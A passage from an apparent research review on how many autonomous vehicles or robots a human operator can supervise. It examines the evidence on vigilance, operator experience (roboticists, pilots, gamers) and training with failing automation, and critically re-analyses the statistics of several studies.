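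In their review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) are also sceptical of very high ratios. They note that some commercial models have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles, and argue that companies should limit or avoid some remote roles even where they are technically possible. They point to communication delays, divided attention and poorer awareness of the car's surroundings. These are good reasons to doubt that one person could monitor 30 cars continuously, but weaker objections to a service whose cars can wait safely for an answer.

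### When extra interventions help

An intervention can be useful even when the vehicle did not strictly need it. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues found that operators who guided a team of vehicles could find up to 50% more targets than operators who simply accepted the software's plans.

Each operator in this MIT experiment supervised two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat. These vehicles had to search for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. They divided the work by auction. Each vehicle bid for a task according to how much the task would improve that vehicle's own plan, neighbouring vehicles exchanged bids, and the highest bidder took the task. The operator chose which tasks to include, could order a search of a particular area, and had to approve new plans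 and weapon launches.

The software planned its search paths only four waypoints ahead, because the calculation required grows exponentially with the length of the path. It could therefore search the nearby area well but neglect a distant one. A person looking at the whole map could see the neglected area and send a vehicle there.

After about half an hour of training, participants did three ten-minute missions. A green button and a sound alerted them to an improved plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. The researchers compared the participants with a single "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted each plan in about half a second and never ordered a search.

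| Measure | Active operators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Area searched | Up to 30% better at the two shorter intervals, with no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time that targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Guidance helped with search because people were good at judging where to look and when to look there again. Tracking depends on quickly calculating the positions and speeds of several moving objects, and the software already tracked targets 79–99% of the time.

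How much an operator can improve a mission also depends on how often the software interrupts, even when the number of vehicles stays at four. Active operators searched less area and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds, but they did about as well at 45 seconds as at 120. The display showed either the map or the comparison of plans, so frequent prompts may have kept operators away from the map, where their judgement was most useful. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as the interval grew, probably because the vehicles had more spare time to search between new tasks.

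Cummings and colleagues based the 50% figure on only the nine of the 31 original participants who consistently reviewed the plans when prompted. These nine changed about 30% of the software's plans. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes, and performed significantly worse. The result therefore shows what people can add when they work well with the software, rather than what the average person adds. The study would have been more useful for staffing decisions if the researchers had also compared all 31 participants with the obedient operator.

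The experiment also does not show whether two vehicles would have been better than four. Active operators were busy 44% of the time, well below the 70% level at which performance tends to suffer, so they may have been able to supervise more vehicles. But the 44% excludes the time they spent watching.

The time an operator gains from supervising fewer vehicles is more useful in some jobs than in others. An operator with fewer drones can spend more time thinking about where to search, and may find more targets. An operator with fewer robotaxis has less room to improve, because most stopped cars are waiting for a light to change and need no help. The Coventry experiment is a better guide to supervising robotaxis.

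### Hours with little to do

Ten-minute missions can't show how operators behave when little happens for hours. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, tested this with a long search, track and destroy mission designed to give operators little to do. The operators were distracted most of the time, and they spent less time attending to the mission with each hour.

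Some of these operators performed better than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload, and some performed worse. The software kept the vehicles working while people were distracted, so a lapse in attention did not necessarily cause the mission to fail.

Operators also created work for themselves. They tended to be about equally busy however much work the mission required, and much busier than necessary. Busier operators were better at finding and destroying targets but made it harder for the software to track those targets. This fits the MIT results, in which people helped with search but could not improve tracking. It also resembles the micro-management of three cars in Coventry, since operators with spare time used it whether or not the vehicles benefited.

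The best operators in Hart's experiment gave more of their attention to the mission. Some coped with boredom by concentrating intensely throughout, while others stayed engaged by switching their attention back and forth. Operators with video game experience were worse at destroying hostile targets, whereas the nine successful operators in the ten-minute missions played more games than average. Someone who does well in a short trial may therefore be a poor choice for a long, quiet shift.

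Distraction is much more serious when an operator has to notice something quickly. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people monitor the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Over that time, people detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. This decline, known as the vigilance decrement, occurred with only one vehicle to monitor.

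The two main explanations for why people miss hazards have opposite implications for the number of vehicles. If people are bored, giving them more to do might keep them alert, but if sustained watching exhausts them, more vehicles would make them miss more. Participants in the 2018 experiment rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, which fits exhaustion better than boredom.

The researchers tested the two explanations in a follow-up with 60 drivers. The automated car travelled along a foggy road past vehicles waiting at junctions. About one in 19 of these vehicles stuck out into the car's lane, and participants pressed a button when they saw one that did. Half of the participants passed a waiting vehicle every two seconds and the other half every four seconds. The busier group detected a smaller share of the hazards, which is the opposite of what the boredom explanation predicts.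 Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that drivers' ability to respond to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes.

This is good evidence that more things to inspect can make monitoring worse, even when the operator has only one vehicle. But the task was unusually hard because each waiting vehicle was visible for only about a third of a second, so anyone who looked away missed it. A stopped robotaxi stays on the screen, and an operator who looks away for five seconds can still see it afterwards. The follow-up also did not test a really quiet shift, since even the slower group had 15 vehicles to judge every minute. Boredom could still be the larger problem for someone who has nothing to judge for half an hour.

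Most of the decline in the follow-up happened between the first and second ten-minute periods. The Coventry trials lasted only 15 minutes, so they may have ended before the full effect appeared. False alarms also fell over time, which suggests that some participants became less willing to press the button at all. If the same happens to fleet operators, a person who micro-manages three cars at the start of a shift might miss real problems by the end.

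### One car and full attention

One vehicle per operator is the lowest possible ratio, so the mistakes people make with one car show how much lowering the ratio can achieve. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied 106 drivers on a test track. Each rode for 30 minutes in a highly reliable self-driving car that followed another car. The car in front then steered around an object in the lane, either a stationary dummy car or a filled garbage bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react.

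In the first experiment, the automated car braked by itself. Only six of the 30 drivers steered away, and one was asleep. In the other two, the car did not brake, so the driver had to act. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it.

These drivers had one vehicle and a clear view. Reminders kept their eyes on the road, and some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Before driving, they had received instructions on the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it. Yet many of those who crashed expected the car to deal with the object. In the second experiment, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 for those who avoided the object. One driver almost began to steer but stopped, thinking that the car would do it.

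Supervising fewer vehicles can't correct an operator's false expectation about what a vehicle will do. An operator could watch a single robotaxi approach an obstacle, understand the scene and still wait for the software to respond. In terms of situation awareness, the operator sees the obstacle but predicts the wrong outcome.

The 28% figure probably shouldn't be applied directly to remote operators. The drivers worked for the carmaker Volvo, and some said afterwards that hitting the object probably would not have been dangerous in a controlled test. They might have been more cautious on a public road. But a remote monitor can't feel the car move and sees the object with a delay, so three seconds would be even less adequate. If a company needs its operators to intervene that quickly, assigning fewer vehicles to each operator is unlikely to be enough on its own.

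Experiencing a failure may reduce excessive trust only temporarily. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that drivers' trust in a simulated automated car fell immediately after a failure and then recovered fully. Drivers watched more closely when the simulated drive was riskier, but an operator whose cars fail once a month would probably trust them completely for most of that month.

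### An experiment that could answer the question

None of these studies shows whether supervising five cars over a working day is safer than supervising three or nine. According to NC State, Feng lists the safe number of vehicles and shift length as open questions. A convincing experiment would have operators work full shifts with several fleet sizes, in varying order, with rare failures that come without warning.

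To test whether operators with fewer cars check the messages or only act on them sooner, researchers would need some cars to send the wrong message. A few would get stuck without requesting help, a few would report that all was well while making a mistake, and others would request help they did not need. The researchers would also need to vary the number of problems separately from the number of cars, for example by comparing three cars that often have problems with nine reliable ones. Otherwise they could not tell whether operators improved because they had fewer screens to watch or fewer problems to solve.

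The main obstacle is the number of hours this would take. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers need about 200 failures at each fleet size to distinguish reliably between an operator who notices 90% of failures and one who notices 80%. If each car gets stuck silently once every 100 hours, an operator with five cars sees one such failure every 20 hours. Collecting 200 failures would then take 4,000 hours of watching, or 500 eight-hour shifts. With three cars, it would take more than 800 shifts.

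Staging one failure an hour would reduce this to 25 shifts per fleet size, but operators would learn to expect failures that frequent. A company with a large fleet could get closer to real conditions by occasionally inserting a recorded failure into an ordinary shift, as long as the test never distracted an operator from a car that really needed help.

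## Whether prior experience improves interventions

An operator who knows a robot well may realise that it usually frees itself a few seconds after stopping, which a newcomer would not know. Knowing when to leave a vehicle alone could save a lot of attention across a fleet. Relevant experience can be with the particular system, with robots in general, with flying aircraft or controlling air traffic, or with video games. Few applicants will have used a company's own system, so the company has to decide whether to prefer roboticists, pilots, controllers or gamers. The best evidence is for experience with robots, although it comes from very few experienced people.

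### Novices and experts watching the same robot

The most direct comparison comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang and colleagues had 27 people supervise one simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another 11 were intermediates who knew something about AI and robotics but had never used this simulator. The other five had substantial experience with the simulator or with AI and robotics.

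Each mission was a recording, so every participant saw the robot do the same things. During the mission, the robot ran into a planned problem, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel or at a dead end. Participants could step in once per mission by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to, which stopped the recording. The researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint and measured how much of the tunnel it covered.

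| Group | When they stepped in | Where they sent the robot | Area the robot then covered | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Earliest | Often in an unhelpful direction | Not significantly more than the robot alone | 7.0 |
| Intermediates | Closer to the planned failure | Often in an unhelpful direction | More than the robot alone | 4.2 |
| Experienced | Closer to the planned failure | Consistently away from the problem | More than the robot alone, and the most overall | 6.8 |

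Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself, and one of them thought afterwards that waiting even longer would have been better. In one mission, novices and intermediates directed the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising that it would have difficulty there.

In another mission, the robot did better without help. Its only serious mistake came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Few participants noticed this mistake, and the interventions participants made mostly reduced the area the robot covered.

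The intermediates were as new to the simulator as the novices, but their robots covered significantly more ground, so general knowledge of robots seems to transfer to an unfamiliar system. The difference between intermediates and experienced participants was borderline, so the study shows little about what more years with the same system add.

Only 19 of the 27 participants rated their confidence, but the novices among them were as confident as the experts. If that is typical, a manager can't identify the operators who need help by asking how confident they are.

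Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to spot the problem. If it did, the novices' habit of stepping in early would matter less, but their poor choice of where to send the robot would matter just as much.

### How far to trust the CSIRO results

These differences are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The 27 participants did four missions each, for a total of 108 trials. The analysis has 96 residual degrees of freedom, which is 108 minus the 12 combinations of group and mission, so it appears to treat every trial as independent. But four decisions by one cautious person are less informative than four decisions by different people. A comparison between the three groups should be based on the 27 people, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom.

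This could change the conclusions. The test's F value compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With 24 degrees of freedom, F must be at least about 3.40 to be statistically significant. For the timing of interventions, F was 5.35, but the corrected value would fall below 3.40 if the correlation between each person's four times were more than about 0.2. That seems likely, because someone who steps in early once will probably do so again. For the position of the waypoints, F was 3.40, so any positive correlation between each person's results would make the result non-significant.

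The results for area covered are also inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.036 for the overall test but p-values below 0.001 for some differences between pairs of groups. With that overall result, no pair could have a p-value below about 0.02. The comparison between novices and the robot alone is particularly uncertain because there seems to have been only one unaided robot run per mission.

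The rule of one intervention per mission may have put novices at a disadvantage. A novice who intervened before the planned failure had used up the only waypoint, so the robot might then have had no help when the failure occurred. A real operator could intervene again. Because the robot got into difficulty in every mission, the experiment also could not test whether experienced people avoid intervening when a vehicle is working properly. Bogg and Birrell's participants often intervened in such cases when they had only three cars.

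Novices may well step in too early and choose worse waypoints, since participants' explanations fit this pattern. But a study with five experienced people and 11 novices can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.6 standard deviations. Participants also supervised only one robot, so they didn't have to decide which vehicle to attend to.

### What two experts added to a team of robots

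*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tests how much expert operators can add to the performance of real robots. The study used the system with which CSIRO's team tied for the top score in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that search tunnels and caves. Its two expert operators each had about 100 earlier runs. The paper describes 16 missions, but only 12 compare operators with full autonomy. The other four were recordings of earlier cave runs.

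In those 12 missions, three or four ground robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin representing a survivor. An operator first led the robots through a course and then watched them search the same course alone. Even in the autonomous runs, the operator confirmed which of the robots' detections were real, because the detection software raised many false alarms.

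| Pair of missions | Objects found with an operator leading | Objects found by the robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the robots' total as 81, but that seems to include two objects the operator confirmed after time ran out.

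Seven of the 11 extra objects came from a single pair of missions on course 2. The robots searching alone did not get past a narrow gap, and the operator thought a couple of waypoints would probably have got them through. Without that pair, the operator-led teams found 95% of the objects and the robots alone found 90%. In the other autonomous run on the same course, the robots found 14 objects, twice as many as in the run that stopped at the gap, so luck had a large effect.

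Teams with an operator found more objects than the robots alone in three of the six pairs and the same number in the other three. On course 3, one operator-led team took about four minutes longer than the robots alone to find all 16 objects. The experts helped mainly by rescuing a mission that had gone badly wrong, and they could add little to one that was going well.

Operators drove the robots directly for only about two minutes per mission on average. For 70% of the mission time, the robots worked semi-independently on tasks or in areas that the operator had prioritised. They covered about 11% more unique ground this way than they did alone. There were two emergency stops with operators leading and three without, which the researchers describe as a 34% reduction in the rate. But five stops cannot be split more evenly between two conditions, so this is no evidence that operators made the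 robots safer.

Operators were also slower to process detections when they led the robots. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when leading, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots worked alone. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Some of this gap may be due to the order of the runs, because the autonomous run always came second, when the operator had just seen the same objects in the same places.

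These trials show what an expert adds to a team of robots, but they could not compare experts with novices because the system was too difficult for novices to use. Even after about 100 hours of experience with the system, the operators still underestimated it. Watching the autonomous runs increased their trust, and they said they would intervene less in future. One described an earlier cave run in which operators took over because they lacked confidence in the software, then rolled robots over and damaged them.

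An operator who always steps in never finds out whether the robot would have managed alone. Years of experience can therefore leave a habit of intervening unnecessarily uncorrected, unless the operator holds back often enough to see what the robot does without help.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Pilots understand weather, airspace and how aircraft behave, but they are used to sitting inside one aircraft and sensing its movements. Air traffic controllers follow many aircraft on a screen and switch between them, which is much closer to supervising a fleet. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) therefore predicted that pilots would be more accurate and controllers faster.

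The participants were 24 university students: eight learning to fly, eight studying air traffic control and eight studying human factors, who served as a control group. A simulated drone followed a preset route and sent back 15 images per mission. Software marked vehicles as threats and was right 80% of the time, so participants had to check each image. They also had to respond when an unexpected aircraft appeared or a status light changed colour.

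| Measure | Flight students | Air traffic control students | Human factors students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly | 97.5% | 91.1% | 98.0% |
| Time to process an image | 4.1 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Time to deal with an unexpected aircraft | 8.9 s | 6.3 s | 6.5 s |
| Workload (out of 100) | 27 | 46 | 42 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The air traffic control students' lower accuracy amounts to about one image per mission. Their scores also varied much more than those of the other groups, so one or two people may account for most of the gap.

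The experiment would have detected only large effects, and even a perfect understanding of airspace would have helped participants almost not at all. The threats differed from other vehicles in colour, and most were obvious at a glance. Many participants ignored the map because they could do everything from the top of the screen. The study is therefore weak evidence against hiring pilots or controllers, particularly as none of the participants was a working professional.

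The difference in workload came closest to significance (p = 0.053). Reynolds suggests that the flight students may have rated the work as easy because they compared it with flying a real aircraft. If so, workload ratings from people with different backgrounds are not directly comparable. A company that used these ratings to assign vehicles might give pilots more than other operators, even if the pilots had no more attention to spare.

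Professional experience doesn't guarantee good supervision either. Most of the Wing pilots responded slowly to the rising wind. That study included only pilots, so it can't show whether non-pilots would have done worse.

### Video game players

Gamers practise following several moving objects and reacting quickly to a screen. In Reynolds' experiment, the two fastest of the 24 participants were the only two who played video games for more than five hours a week. If gaming made no difference, the chance of this would be one in 276. However, Reynolds noticed the pattern after the experiment and had not set out to test it, and striking coincidences are easy to find in a large enough set of background information.

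*Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) compared gamers, private pilots and professional pilots. In the study, 60 people made 21 decisions during a simulated drone cargo flight, at three levels of danger. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that gamers and professional pilots were the most confident, but gamers were less overconfident. It also reported that gamers' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy at every level of danger.

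Operators with well-judged confidence know when to ask a colleague for a second opinion, but the CSIRO novices felt as sure as the experts. *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?*, in Air & Space Magazine, reports that the gamers in Wheatcroft's study also had experience of flight simulation, so their advantage may have come from simulated flying rather than gaming in general.

All the groups in Wheatcroft's study were more confident in decisions the aircraft controlled than in their own manual interventions. This could make operators hesitate to intervene when the software is wrong, whatever their background.

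Evidence from other tasks also suggests that gamers have an advantage. Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues (2022), in *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload*, found that gaming experience was linked to both performance and workload in simulated search-and-rescue missions. Ramallo-Luna, González-Torre and colleagues, in *Strategic Advantage in the sky. Gaming Expertise and Operational Efficiency*, compared 22 gamers with 29 non-gamers on simulated drone flights, and the gamers reported lower workload. But participants in the second study flew the drone manually, which requires different skills from supervising a fleet.

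Some of the benefit may come from familiarity with the controls. In *A Natural Human-Drone Embodied Interface*, people with more video game and keyboard experience flew a drone better with conventional controls. When participants steered with their bodies instead, gaming experience made no measurable difference. Better general attention or spatial skills should have helped with both types of control. If familiarity is the main benefit, non-gamers should catch up after practising at the real control desk.

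Gamers may also lose their advantage when the work is slow, as Hart's long, quiet drone missions suggest.

Gaming experience also affects how far laboratory results apply to real operators. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people supervised four simulated drones. More than half had played video games for over three years, and more than half had no drone experience. Their results may be a poor guide to how experienced operators would handle four drones.

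### Selection or experience

Even a reliable difference between gamers and non-gamers would not prove that gaming makes people better operators. People with good spatial ability or good attentional control (the ability to concentrate on one thing and switch to another when necessary) may enjoy games more and therefore play more. They might have been good operators even if they had never played games.

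The problem is more serious for pilots, because training schemes select them. Air forces reject applicants who do badly on aptitude tests, and some of those they accept drop out. Professional pilots would therefore probably differ from the general population in ability even if flying taught them nothing useful for supervision.

*High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, a study of military selection tests, shows how this can distort results. Enlisted personnel and naval flight students took tests that involved tracking a moving aircraft. When the researchers combined the two groups, those who used flight simulator games more as adults did better on the airplane tracking test, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.32. Among the flight students alone, the correlations were 0.17 to 0.23, and among the enlisted personnel none was significant.

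The combined figures may be higher because flight students play more flight simulators and also track better for other reasons. Even a correlation of 0.32 would explain only about 10% of the variation between people. The correlations also tended to shrink over repeated attempts, possibly because people with less simulator experience improved faster. Selecting people for their gaming history might therefore give an employer an advantage only until everyone has had some practice.

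One remedy is to match the groups on other characteristics that might explain a difference between them. *Navigation Experience and Mental Representations of the Environment* compared 18 student pilots with 18 non-pilots, chosen from 49 who were tested so that they matched the pilots on sex and how often they played video games. This makes gaming a less likely explanation for any difference between the groups. But matching only works for characteristics that researchers measure, and the pilots might still have had better spatial ability before they learned to fly.

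If employers can identify good operators, they don't necessarily need to know whether ability or experience is responsible. According to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, the US Navy developed a test called StealthAdapt to select operators. Candidates play a search-and-rescue game in which they must save as many people as possible before time runs out, while following chat messages and watching fuel levels. The Navy combines the result with a personality assessment and information about the candidate's background.

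Testing people on a similar task is probably more useful than asking how many hours they play video games, because it measures the skill directly. It would still be a poor way to select people for long, quiet shifts, unless the Navy also tested whether they stayed attentive when nothing was happening.

The distinction does matter for improving an existing workforce. Giving operators more practice at gaming or flying could help only if these activities build useful skills, rather than just attracting people who already have them. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning non-gamers to play either an action game or a slow puzzle game for several weeks, then testing them as operators.

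### Comparing experts and novices with several vehicles

For staffing, it matters most whether experience allows an operator to supervise more vehicles. An expert's advantage could grow or shrink as the number of vehicles increases, and there are equally good reasons to expect either.

The vehicle in the earlier fan-out example runs for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. A novice who responds to every problem has a fan-out of seven. If half of the problems would clear up quickly without help, an expert who recognises and ignores them would need to intervene only every 240 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 240/20 + 1 = 13. This calculation leaves out the time the expert spends deciding which problems are harmless.

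A novice with many vehicles has no time to interfere with all of them. Some problems will clear up before the novice attends to them, so a heavy workload could produce the same result as an expert's decision to wait. An expert with too many vehicles may also lose the time needed to use good judgement. In either case, novices and experts would perform more alike as the number of vehicles rose.

Existing studies make only parts of the necessary comparison between novices and experts supervising different numbers of vehicles. The CSIRO experiment included novices and experts but only one robot. Porat and colleagues tested experts with several numbers of drones but had no novices. The eight operators in their three-drone comparison had four to eight years of experience. Their attention was still limited, though experience may have raised the limit.

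A better experiment would give experts and novices the same missions with, say, one, four and eight vehicles, in varying order. Participants could intervene as often as they liked. Some vehicles would recover without help, some would stay stuck and others would have no problem, so that researchers could count missed problems and unnecessary interventions. Some of the experts should know the system, and others should know only robotics, aviation or games.

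Finding enough experts would be difficult. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 26 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. They could need many more to detect a change in the experts' advantage between one vehicle and eight. Jiang and colleagues included every expert available to them and had only five.

Robotaxi companies are much better placed to do this because they employ enough remote agents to follow the same people over time. They could show each new agent a set of recorded requests in the first week and a similar set after six months. Comparing agents with their earlier selves would remove most of the selection problem, if the company also kept the early results of agents who left. A control group that took both tests without doing the job in between would show how much of any improvement came from taking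 the first test.

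## Whether training improves supervision

A company has to train recruits on its own vehicles, whatever their background. Good training could teach them what a vehicle's sensors cannot detect, which would give them a better idea of when to doubt its messages. Seeing how often the vehicle succeeds and fails should bring their trust closer to its real reliability. They can also practise scanning a screen and choosing which vehicle to help first, and in one afternoon on a simulator they can see failures that they might meet once a year at work.

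Information alone is often not enough. Volvo's test drivers knew that they had to supervise their automated car, and many still crashed.

Training also needs to raise some operators' trust in automation and lower others'. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Wheeler Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) warns that military operators may trust new automation too little or too much. It also cites a 2012 recommendation from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, for training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". Such training would have suited CSIRO's two expert operators, who underestimated their robots, but it would have made Volvo's drivers worse at supervising.

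### Training the operator or adapting the system

The main alternative to training is to change the system. Jiang and colleagues found in their CSIRO experiment that novices stepped in earliest, and they favour adapting the system to the operator. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues likewise look for design requirements that would help pilots intervene in automated drone flights.

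Changes to the system have produced some of the largest improvements in this field. In a study by Porat and colleagues, better displays tripled the number of aircraft that operators could monitor, and in one by Barr and colleagues, software advice helped people find more targets. A better display also helps every operator at once, while training has to be repeated for each recruit and revised whenever the vehicles' software changes.

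However, a display can only show what the software has detected. When the software misinterprets the road and does not detect the error, the operator must rely on the video and some knowledge of how such cars fail, so the case for training is strongest for failures that the system does not report. Adapting the system to each operator requires a measure of that person's skill, and self-rated confidence is a poor one.

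### Practising with alarms that fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested training for failures of this kind. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, then diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. One student did not follow the instructions, which left 23.

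The students spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then failed to report two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. For the other half, it reported all ten correctly.

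In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Measure | Practised with missed alarms | Warned only |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
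| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to two of 11 people and eight of 10. The groups were small, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap (p < 0.01).

The advantage had gone by the second missed alarm, because the students who had only been warned had then experienced a real failure. They seem to have learned about as much from that one failure as the others had learned from training. The benefit of training was therefore limited to the first failure, which does no harm in a simulator but could do a great deal if a car is stuck on a railway line.

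The training did not help with the wrong diagnosis. Most of the students who followed it had not checked all the readings they needed, but about one in five had looked at every reading that would have proved it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. In both experiments, people learned to distrust only the function that had failed.

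A robotaxi operator faces the same two problems. A car may not request help when it needs it, or it may request help and suggest a bad path. If the results apply to robotaxis, practice with cars that fail to request help will not make operators more critical of suggested paths, and a company would have to train operators for each problem separately.

These findings are compatible with those of a review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a decision aid uncritically. It found both problems in experts as well as beginners. But simple practice usually means practice with automation that works, which teaches people that they can rely on it. Bahner and colleagues' trainees practised with failures, which reduced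 the problem, although 18% still missed the first silent fault.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, because the students took the test on the same day as the training. In Ebinger and colleagues' driving study, trust fell after a failure and then recovered fully, so the extra checking might fade too. The aid also missed 20% of the training faults, far more than a company would tolerate in a real fleet. Operators trained with so many misses might become too suspicious and intervene when nothing is wrong, but the experiment did not measure unnecessary interventions.

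### Learning to fly by hand

Military drone pilots have traditionally learned to fly by hand before learning to supervise. The usual argument is that automation hands over control when conditions are worst, so operators need manual skills they have had little recent chance to practice. But manual training is slow and expensive, and a delivery-drone operator may never steer a drone.

Blitch (2012), in *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, tested whether automation hinders learning. Twenty undergraduates learned to fly a simulated Predator, a large military drone, in four sessions of about an hour. They practised slowing down, then turning, then descending, with 20 one-minute attempts at each. For half of them, an autopilot managed height and speed during the turns, so they only had to bank the aircraft. Everyone then tried five times to land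 the aircraft by hand, which nobody had practised.

The students who had used the autopilot strayed further from the correct descent path than the others, with an average error of 186 compared with 124. They also did worse on two other measures of landing accuracy, but those differences were not significant.

This is weak evidence that the autopilot did harm. The difference in descent error has a p-value of about 0.04, but the usual correction for testing three measures requires a value below 0.017. More importantly, the groups already differed before anyone had used the autopilot. In the first block of practice, the manual group met the simulator's standard in an average of 5.7 out of 20 attempts, compared with 1.3 for the group that would later use the autopilot. The manual group may just have had better pilots, although that early gap was just short of statistical significance.

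Blitch cites supporting evidence from another task, in which Clegg and colleagues had beginners run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Automation gave trainees an early advantage that faded as they practised. When the researchers removed the automation for the final test, performance fell among people whose training had introduced it automatically, and withdrawing it gradually did not solve the problem.

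The landing and plant tests both measured manual control. Researchers at Duke University have made a comparison more relevant to supervision, between people who supervise with and without manual training. Their *Experimental Overview* describes a plan for 36 people in three groups. One group learns to fly a drone with on-screen joysticks and is tested that way. Another learns only to supervise, by setting waypoints on a map. The third learns both methods and is tested on supervising.

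In the test, participants send a drone into a damaged nuclear plant to read a control panel. They then hear an explosion, the layout changes, and they have to find another way out. The researchers predicted that people trained in both methods would cope better with this surprise than people trained only to supervise. Under the plan, the first group had a clear advantage because its training included lessons on navigation and emergencies that the supervision-only course left out.

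The prediction seems to have failed. Kim (2018), in *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to the same three types of training. Those trained only to supervise did better than those trained only to fly by hand, but those trained in both did unexpectedly poorly. Kim concluded that extra training can damage existing skills. *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, which Kim co-wrote with Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, used statistical models of participants' behaviour and found that people trained in both methods were worse at choosing the right action at the right time than people trained only to supervise.

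One plausible explanation is that people with two sets of habits sometimes use the wrong one. For example, they might make the constant small corrections needed for joystick flying when a drone is following waypoints and should be left alone. The result is uncertain because 36 people would leave only about 12 in each group. Zhou and colleagues also found that the advantage of the supervisory interface over a more manual one was not statistically significant.

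Cummings, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements*, found another drawback. Their participants searched for targets with drones, using different amounts of automation and with or without training in basic skills. This training did not change search times, but novices who had both the training and software that proposed targets misclassified more targets, which suggests that they relied too much on the software. More experienced operators made significantly fewer of these errors when the software was wrong.

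These experiments give little reason to teach manual flying to people who will only supervise. There is more reason to teach manual control to operators who may have to take over, such as Tesla's, but they would need to practise with the car and controls they will use.

### Practice without guidance on priorities

Operators often have two jobs that compete for their attention, and practice may improve one at the expense of the other. In Reddy, Shewokis and Izzetoglu (2022), *Individual differences in skill acquisition and transfer*, 13 novices operated the camera of a simulated drone that flew itself. They had to scan an entire assigned area and also find and track a red bus. After a five-minute tutorial, they did five sessions of about 12 minutes each, three in simulated daylight and two in simulated evening or early-morning light. The researchers told them to treat both jobs as equally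 important.

Over the daylight sessions, six people scanned more of the area but got no better at finding the bus. The other seven scanned less and appeared to get better at finding it. Reddy and colleagues conclude that each person chose one job to concentrate on, despite the instructions.

The researchers grouped people by whether their scanning had improved or declined, so the two groups were bound to change in opposite directions. The people who declined had also scanned significantly better in the first session. People who score unusually well by luck tend to score lower next time, so chance could explain some of the pattern. The improvement in finding the bus would be better evidence of a deliberate choice, but the changes in that score across sessions were not statistically significant.

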